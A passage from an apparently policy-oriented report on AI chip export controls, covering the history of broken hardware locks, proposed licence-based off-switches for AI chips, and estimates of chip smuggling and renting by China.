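Microsoft cut back Palladium in 2004, and the main product to come out of it was disk encryption, which protects the files on a stolen laptop. But the security chips spread anyway. Microsoft began requiring a newer version in most new Windows 10 computers in 2016, and Windows 11 officially requires one. Apple has put its own security processor in iPhones since 2013. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that iPhones use such features to block unauthorised apps, Google uses them to check the chips in its data centres, and many online games use them to prevent cheating.

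Unlike Clipper, these chips came inside products that people already wanted, and they often did something useful for the owner. Anderson's warning proved more accurate for phones than for PCs. Some banking apps now won't run on a phone if the owner has replaced its software, even to make the phone more secure.

Wide adoption of remote attestation doesn't show that it works against a determined owner. Ansari lists repeated successful attacks on Intel's SGX, a protected area inside its processors. In October 2025, university researchers built a device for less than $1,000 that sat between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract attestation keys from current Intel and AMD systems, and showed that an attacker with those keys could also undermine Nvidia's protected mode for AI chips. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks of this type, because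 they designed these features mainly to reassure customers who rent somebody else's machine.

### Consoles and other locks compared

Console makers have a strong reason to restrict what owners can do with their consoles, because they often sell the machines cheaply and profit from the games. This table compares how long several locks held.

| Lock | On sale | First break that owners could use | Time |
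|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | Early 1997 | October 1999 | About 2½ years |
| Microsoft Xbox | November 2001 | Mid-2002 | About 6 months |
| HD-DVD encryption | April 2006 | December 2006 | About 8 months |
| Sony PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | August 2010 | Nearly 4 years |
| Microsoft Xbox One | November 2013 | 2024, for part of the system | More than 10 years |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | About 13 months |
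| Nvidia mining limiter | February 2021 | August 2021 in part; May 2022 in full | 6 to 15 months |

The first Xbox had a fault similar to the DVD's. Andrew Huang, a graduate student, intercepted a secret key as it passed between two chips, and other consoles used the same key.

The PlayStation 3 lasted much longer, partly because Sony at first let owners install Linux, so hobbyists had less reason to attack it. Sony withdrew that option in April 2010, and within a year hackers had broken the lock. This does not prove that the withdrawal prompted the break, since one hacker had already announced a partial break that January. The worst damage came from Sony's own mistake. The company signed approved software with a private key that it never put in any console, but it reused a number that should have been random for each signature. In December 2010 a group of hackers showed that anyone could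 calculate the private key from the signatures, and so approve any program for every PlayStation 3 then on sale.

The Nintendo Switch contained an Nvidia processor with a flaw in its permanent startup code. Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million consoles by the time researchers published the flaw. No software update could repair them, so Nintendo could fix the flaw only in consoles it had not yet made.

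Microsoft applied several of these lessons to the Xbox One. Its engineers assumed the owner would attack the hardware, and kept the important secrets inside the main chip. From 2016, owners could run their own programs in a cheap developer mode. Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer, said in a 2019 talk that the company wanted a physical attack to cost more than about ten games. Most owners would then find it cheaper to buy the games.

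### Nvidia's limit on mining

Nvidia's attempt to restrict what customers could calculate is the closest of these cases to an AI chip licence. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers. That February, Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a card with a limiter that recognised mining calculations and roughly halved their speed. The company said that a secure exchange between the chip, its built-in software and the driver (the program through which a computer controls the card) would prevent people from removing the limit.

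In March Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that lifted the limit. It withdrew the driver, but owners had already saved copies. Nvidia extended a revised limiter to other cards that spring. By August new mining software had recovered about 70 per cent of full speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released a program that restored full speed on most cards. Owners could install the program without opening the card or altering the chip.

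Still, the limiter had some effect for most of the period when Nvidia needed it. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, four months after the complete break. A miner who had bought a limited card at the start would have earned less than expected for over a year.

### Why some locks lasted longer

An attacker pays once to find a method and then pays again for each device. If the research costs *F*, opening each device costs *c*, and people want to open *n* devices, then

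cost per device = *F* ÷ *n* + *c*

For DeCSS, *c* was almost nothing and *n* was in the millions, so even very expensive research would have cost each user pennies. Better design raises *F*, as on the Xbox One. When more people have a reason to attack, somebody is more likely to do the research, and its cost is split among more users. A developer mode lets hobbyists do what they want without breaking the lock, so fewer people have a reason to attack it.

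Changing the keys can make attackers repeat part of their research, as AACS did with each new batch of discs. Online checks can make a device less useful once its lock is broken. In 2009 Microsoft barred as many as a million modified Xbox 360 consoles from its online games service. The ban hurt owners who wanted to play against friends, but a secret data centre can train a model without connecting to Nvidia.

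Only the cost per device, *c*, stays the same however many people share the method. Suppose research on an AI chip's lock costs $100 million. Spread over 10,000 chips, that is $10,000 each, a third of a $30,000 purchase price, and a government might pay it. If each chip also needed $50,000 of laboratory work, the total would be $90,000 per chip, triple the purchase price, and buying more chips could reduce only the $10,000 research share.

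### Licences to operate a chip

CNAS proposed that AI chips should run only while they hold an "operating licence", a digital permission that the maker or a regulator renews periodically. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts: the licence, a meter that counts how much work the chip does, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The paper cites Intel On Demand, under which customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already have. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using the same idea as a pause button, by giving each chip a limited number of calculations.

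A single meter or switch would give attackers a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would instead scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each would work like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance of work is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority that grants licences.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number with its private key.
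4. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into the circuit, and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops performing a small but essential job, such as an addition or the routing of data.

The chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission, because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded room. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up

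10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

of the transistors in an Nvidia H100. The chip holds no secret for an attacker to extract, unlike a DVD player or the keys used for location checks. (Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, would avoid the same weakness in location checks by recognising each chip from its physical quirks.)

Petrie argues that this reverses the usual advantage in computer security, since the attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. A rough calculation shows why reliability matters so much. If an attacker must alter 5,000 blocks, and each alteration succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that a chip survives is

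0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

If each alteration succeeded 99.99 per cent of the time, about 61 per cent of chips would survive. At one minute per alteration, a single machine would need about 95 years to open 10,000 chips, but a hundred machines would need less than a year. Few companies could assemble such a laboratory, but a large state might be able to.

The design also has weaknesses similar to those of older locks. A programmer might find calculations that avoid the blocked circuits, much as miners found calculations that the limiter didn't recognise. Petrie proposes checking the layout of each chip to rule this out. Anyone who stole the authority's private key could license every chip that relied on it, and Sony's mistake shows that an authority can also reveal its key by accident. To reduce these risks, several parties could share control of the key, and different batches of chips could use different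 keys. But if all copies of a key were destroyed, the chips that relied on it would stop working permanently.

A fault in the blocks themselves would be as hard to repair as the one in the Switch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that fixing such a fault could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Petrie proposes using several types of block on each chip, so that one error wouldn't compromise them all.

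### How ready the technology is

Hardware off-switches are not close to sale. In April 2026, Ansari classed them as still needing research and found no working prototypes. Ansari also doubted that 40,000 transistors would be enough once engineers added defences against attacks that read secrets from a chip's power use or briefly disturb its voltage. The concern about secrets matters less for Petrie's main design, which stores none, but the blocks would still need protection from voltage attacks.

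Existing chips have some of the features a lock would need, including checks that they run only approved software. CNAS suggested that officials could start with a software update for exported chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls that approach "very unlikely to be secure against state actors", though it suggests that security cameras around the machines might help. Sealed enclosures could protect a chip better, but O'Gara and colleagues say most research on them concerns small devices that produce little heat, such as bank cards. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and in a cluster of thousands, even rare false alarms from the enclosures would interrupt training.

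CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and Ansari cites a further four years for enough new chips to replace old ones. If the work had started in December 2026, locked chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Every unlocked chip sold before then would keep working without a licence until it broke or became too slow to be worth running.

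### Which attackers a lock could stop

An ordinary company that wants to avoid fees or reporting duties will probably look for a software flaw, and Ansari thinks known techniques can handle most such attacks. A well-funded smuggling group could also attack the hardware. The main threat Petrie considers is a secret private project with a $1 billion budget. If opening each chip takes weeks of skilled work, such a project might do better to rent unlocked computing elsewhere.

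A state has more options. Its laboratories could open individual chips, but Ansari expects the cost to stop them from opening thousands. The greater danger is that its agents could alter the design or the factory process so that every chip in a production run had a way around the lock. This would restore the attacker's old advantage, because *F* would be large but *c* would be almost zero.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, propose that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they test a fraction *p* of all devices and somebody has tampered with *n* of them, then

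chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If inspectors test one device in a thousand, they have about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device when there are 100, and a 63 per cent chance when there are 1,000. They are almost certain to find one when there are 10,000. These odds hold only if inspectors recognise an alteration when they see it, which is difficult on a chip with 80 billion transistors.

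The number of compromised chips an attacker needs depends on the goal. Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device could be enough to steal a powerful model, and a few would let someone retrain it for a forbidden purpose. Training a leading model from scratch would take a great many. A lock that costs a lot to open on each chip is therefore much better at preventing secret large-scale training than at protecting a finished model.

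Ansari recommends aiming for locks that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because nobody can promise a lock that no state could break. That standard suits a treaty under which countries admit inspectors and would face consequences for cheating. It does little for export controls once a chip has been smuggled into a military laboratory in a country that never agreed to them. No inspector will see the tampering there, so the lock has to withstand it.

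## How much AI computing power escapes control

AI chips on sale today have no lock that could keep them from working in China, so the American controls depend on licences, customs checks and sellers who investigate their customers. By the best public estimate, smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies legally rented about the same amount in other countries. American developers still have several times more computing power than Chinese developers. On reasonable assumptions, smuggling and renting have cut China's delay by about half a year, but it is still more than a year.

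### How researchers estimate smuggling

Smuggling is hidden, so researchers estimate its scale from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have found. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated how many chips reached China illegally in 2024 by two routes. In one, front companies in third countries buy fairly small batches from resellers. In the other, a cloud company buys tens of thousands of chips and sends on between 40 and 99 per cent of them. Grunewald and Fist gave each unknown, such as the number of sellers, a range of plausible values, then drew from those ranges many times in a simulation. The results ran from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. These estimates imply that smuggling supplied between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity that China acquired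 that year, with a median of 10 per cent.

The ranges came partly from reports by six news outlets and from 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces. Taken at face value, the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist warn that some were probably fake. They also say they focused more on how smuggling could succeed than on how it could fail, which would make their estimate too high.

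*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives a larger and more recent estimate. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, and is 90 per cent confident that the figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock.

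Epoch AI reached it by combining two calculations:

- Diversion: it added up twelve public cases, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had noticed. The median was 530,000.
- Resale: it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The median was 700,000.

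The first calculation depends mostly on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of it. That guess is based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said it makes a big difference whether 50 or 90 per cent of smuggling is hidden. If the known cases amount to 300,000 H100-equivalents, the total is 600,000 if 50 per cent is hidden and 3 million if 90 per cent is.

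The two studies agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Epoch AI modelled its resale calculation on the CNAS one, and both use many of the same news reports. Customs records are a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap, but two countries can also record a legitimate shipment differently when it passes through a third.

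C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, found much smaller quantities. It identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, so its totals are a poor measure of the scale of smuggling. The records are more useful for identifying the buyers. Most of the universities and institutions had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry, the users the US government most wanted to stop.

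### What prosecutors and reporters have alleged

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China, based on the plea deal.

A much bigger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged several people connected with Supermicro, a large American server maker, including one of its founders. They alleged that the defendants had sent $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed most of them on to China. The indictment specifies that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that only half of the $2.5 billion got there. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed,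 and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites reports that the buyer was a Bangkok firm called OBON. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred.

The third large case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company late that year, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it hasn't said how many were there. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

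Supermicro and Megaspeed together account for about 90 per cent of the alleged smuggling in Epoch AI's list. If Nvidia did find the missing Megaspeed chips, the total would fall by about two-fifths. But Grunewald cites a later report that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange for about 240,000 banned chips to be moved into China through other companies. The report is based on two people who know the executive. That is more chips than in all twelve of Epoch AI's cases combined, though both counts may include some of the same chips. If the report is true, Epoch AI's guess that three-quarters of smuggling goes unnoticed looks reasonable, or even too low.

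### What Jensen Huang admitted

For years Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's AI chips to China. But after House members questioned him in private for 11 hours on 1 December 2026, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had agreed under oath that some chips had gone there (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

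Two days later, Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips," according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and couldn't control how its chips moved through the supply chain.

The admission confirms that smuggling happens, which few people outside Nvidia still doubted, but it doesn't show how many chips are smuggled. Republicans on the House committee said that Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or why it had stopped. Nvidia has better sales records than any researcher, but it hasn't produced a number, so the outside estimates are still the best available.

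### Chips that Chinese companies rent

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated that Chinese companies rented between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is roughly all the capacity that cloud companies had left to rent after supplying the leading American laboratories, so it doesn't measure actual use. The lower figure comes from deals journalists had reported, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it. ChinaTalk's analysts estimated about 1 million.

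The rule of November 2026 is meant to limit this trade, and its threshold is fairly low. Morrison Foerster explains that it applies once the chips a data centre makes available to Chinese companies have a combined processing score above 12 million. An H100 scores 15,832, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Training a leading model in a reasonable time takes far more than 758 H100s. The rule also counts data centres that operate as one system together, which makes it harder to divide a large rental into small ones. But a customer who only wants to run a finished model can spread the work over unconnected sites, each below the limit. The grace period for existing suppliers runs until mid-February 2027, so it is too early to judge how well the rule works.

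The rule covers chips that go to data centres abroad. It doesn't obviously affect a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips never leave the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would cover such rentals, but the Senate hadn't acted on the House's bill by early December. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, so supporters must either attach it to another bill, such as the annual defence bill, or start again.

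### Licensed sales, Chinese chips and better methods

Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 have so far given China much less computing power than smuggling has. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. Each counts as one H100-equivalent, so the total is about 6 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling. It could grow quickly, since King cites reports that officials allow each customer up to 75,000 chips. But Beijing may limit sales more than Washington does. It restricted imports of the slower H20 soon after the United States allowed exports to resume in 2025.

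Chinese companies also make their own chips. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that they had 41 per cent of China's AI server market in 2025, and that Nvidia's share fell from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent. Mills writes for a small news site, and market share doesn't show how useful the chips are. By early 2025 Chinese developers had trained only two of their 22 notable models on Chinese chips, according to Epoch AI data cited by Grunewald and Fist. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reported that Huawei aimed to make 400,000 AI chips in 2025, but that many had defects and the supply was scattered among developers.

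Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, made 2 to 3 million of the pieces of silicon that Huawei assembles into AI chips. That would be enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million finished chips, several times the median estimate for smuggled Nvidia chips in 2024. US officials were investigating whether TSMC had broken export rules. Counting these chips as Chinese production overstates how far China can replace foreign suppliers and understates how much computing power escaped the controls.

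More efficient training lets a developer do more with the chips it has. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released two models in December 2024 and January 2025 that performed close to the best American ones, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Grunewald and Fist disagree, because DeepSeek trained the models on Nvidia H800s, which China could import legally until October 2023 and which were only 10 to 30 per cent less powerful than the unrestricted version. DeepSeek's founder said that the bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money had "never been the problem for us". American laboratories can also copy published methods, so more efficient training doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between the two countries.

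### How much delay a leak removes

Suppose the compute of the leading developers grows fourfold a year, and a rival's grows just as fast from a lower level. The rival reaches the leaders' present level after

delay in months = 12 × log(lead) ÷ log(4)

where the lead is the leaders' compute divided by the rival's. A tenfold lead is worth about 20 months. If smuggling doubles the rival's compute, the lead falls to fivefold, which is worth about 14 months. The leak has supplied half of the rival's chips but removed less than a third of the delay.

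| Lead | Delay | Delay if the rival doubles its compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 26 months | 20 months |
| 10-fold | 20 months | 14 months |
| 6-fold | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2-fold | 6 months | None |

Because the leaders double their compute every six months, a leak that doubles a rival's compute always shortens the lead by six months. That loss is tolerable when the lead is long, but it can eliminate a short one.

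The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much smuggling has shortened the delay that the controls impose on China. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by importing them legally or making them. Adding 660,000 smuggled ones raises the total by about 55 per cent, which shortens the delay by four months. Epoch AI's full range of smuggling estimates gives two to seven months. If smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's compute, as Grunewald estimates, they have roughly doubled it and shortened the delay by six months.

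Forecasts in *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, are consistent with this. Rhodium expects the United States to have about six times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese firms can use, including rented and smuggled chips. Strictly enforcing controls on renting and smuggling, and ending H200 licences, would raise that to twelve times. By the formula, the delay would grow from about 16 months to 22. The 2030 forecast depends more on Chinese factories than on American enforcement. Even with strict controls, the American lead that year could be anywhere from fivefold to seventeenfold.

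These sums rest on assumptions that may be wrong:

- They treat all chips as equally useful. A thousand small owners can't easily combine their smuggled chips for one training run, so the leak may help Chinese laboratories less than the totals suggest.
- They compare countries, while the race is between laboratories. A Chinese government that gave most of the country's chips to one developer could shorten the delay considerably.
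- They assume steady fourfold growth. If compute only doubled each year, a tenfold lead would last 40 months and a doubling of the rival's compute would cost a year.
- They leave out better methods and copied models, which could let a rival match a capability without matching the compute.

Prices are another sign of how well the controls work. Epoch AI's cases include one broker who sold 4,800 chips for about 28 per cent above the manufacturer's price and another who charged double. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips often cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. A buyer who wanted a few hundred chips that year could get them with little difficulty. The controls mainly limited how many chips China as a whole could get. This limit still holds back Chinese companies that need hundreds of thousands of chips to compete at the frontier,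 but it does little to stop a military institute that needs fifty.

### Whether the enforcers believe in the controls

The United States has spent little on enforcement. Grunewald and Fist report that the Bureau of Industry and Security spent about $55 million on enforcing all its export controls in 2024, and had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. They estimate that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases. The White House asked for $313 million for the bureau in 2026, up from $191 million.

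Frequent reversals have made the bureau's job harder. When officials lifted their ban on the H20 in 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China if the government got 25 per cent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration collects the money as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way to China. At $30,000 a chip, the government's share from 40,000 H200s would be $300 million, well above the bureau's 2025 budget.

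The revenue share makes it harder for officials to justify the controls to everyone else. A freight agent in Malaysia may reasonably doubt that a chip is too dangerous for China if Washington allows its sale there in return for a quarter of the price. Defenders can reply that the licensed chips are older and that taxing them is better than letting Nvidia keep all the profit. That reply would be more convincing if officials checked the buyers carefully, but Mills reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office looked vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund.

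The administration is also divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November 2026 rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it hadn't written. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the bureau. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Commerce didn't put the company on the Entity List until November 2026, 17 months later. Senators want to know why Commerce waited, and Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that the senators authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he failed to appear on 17 December.

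Nvidia has reasons both to overlook smuggling and to prevent it. It gains from every sale, and an exporter faces criminal penalties only for breaking the rules wilfully, so the law gives it some reason not to ask where its chips end up. But Nvidia also risks losing whole markets if smuggling leads Washington to restrict more countries, as happened in November. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that Nvidia had created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Most of these steps look like a response to scandal. Nvidia's board had also briefly removed Huang over his undisclosed relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence.

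Governments in Asia have cooperated to a degree, mostly by enforcing their own laws. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the final destination of $390 million of servers. It is also prosecuting the head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, who has pleaded not guilty. Lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore regardless of US export controls. Local police have less reason to act when nobody has lied and the only violation is a missing US licence. Selling the chips is legal in China, so dealers there can advertise openly.

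### Whether ordinary people resist

Supporters of chip controls sometimes argue that they will meet less popular resistance than earlier controls because ordinary people don't buy data-centre chips. The evidence from the United States mostly supports this. Nearly everyone in Epoch AI's list of cases is a broker, a server company or a cloud company, although one is a college student who sold six chips. Nothing in the US evidence resembles the millions of Americans who used CB radios without a licence.

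Politicians don't behave as if the controls were unpopular. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Tim Scott, the Republican chair, presents the subject as a rare example of agreement between the parties. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, says she has not met "a single American" who wants the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. Senators' speeches don't measure public opinion, and Warren framed the issue so that hardly anyone could disagree. But no senator would talk that way about a control that millions of voters were breaking.

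However, popular resistance has rarely ended a control, so the argument is weaker than its supporters want. The Stationers' opponents in Parliament and the software companies of the 1990s were small groups with money at stake. Nvidia is richer than any of them and has better access to the President, who phoned Huang twice while he was out of his job. The 2025 reversals owed much to Nvidia's lobbying and to bargaining with Beijing, and nothing to public protest.

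Ordinary people may also object once a control affects something they use. A limit on chips for China has no visible effect on Americans, but the order that shut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 immediately interrupted service for paying customers. A limit on American data centres or on running downloaded models would affect even more people. It would be unwise to assume that the lack of resistance to export controls so far would continue if governments began to license domestic computing.

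### Measurements that would narrow the dispute

A random audit would be the best way to estimate the scale of smuggling. Known cases are a biased sample, because investigators look where they already have suspicions. If officials instead picked 1,000 exported chips at random from sales records and couldn't find 20 of them, the estimated share missing would be about 2 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. Smuggled chips tend to disappear in large batches, so officials would need to sample many customers and accept a wider margin. Location checks would make the audit cheaper. Some missing chips would turn out to be in warehouses, or in countries other than China.

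Cloud companies could show how much compute Chinese companies rent by reporting how much they supply to customers with parent companies in China. King isn't aware of any provider that gives the government this figure. The new licence requirement should produce some of this data for foreign data centres, but not for those in the United States. For Huawei's chips, engineers would need to open a sample bought at different dates and identify which factory made the silicon, because an old stockpile of Taiwanese-made chips will run out, while Chinese factories can keep making more.

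Researchers would also need to know how many chips the largest Chinese laboratories can use together in one training run. If that number is close to the American figure, the national totals have been misleading and the delay is short. If they have many scattered chips but no large clusters, even 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents would have done less damage than the number suggests.

None of these counts would show whether the controls keep chips from the Chinese army, because an army needs so few. To find out, American officials would need intelligence on particular institutes, including what they could no longer do. The bureau is poorly placed to gather it. According to Grunewald and Fist, Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limit its investigations inside China, and in May 2024 it reportedly had two employees who spoke Mandarin.
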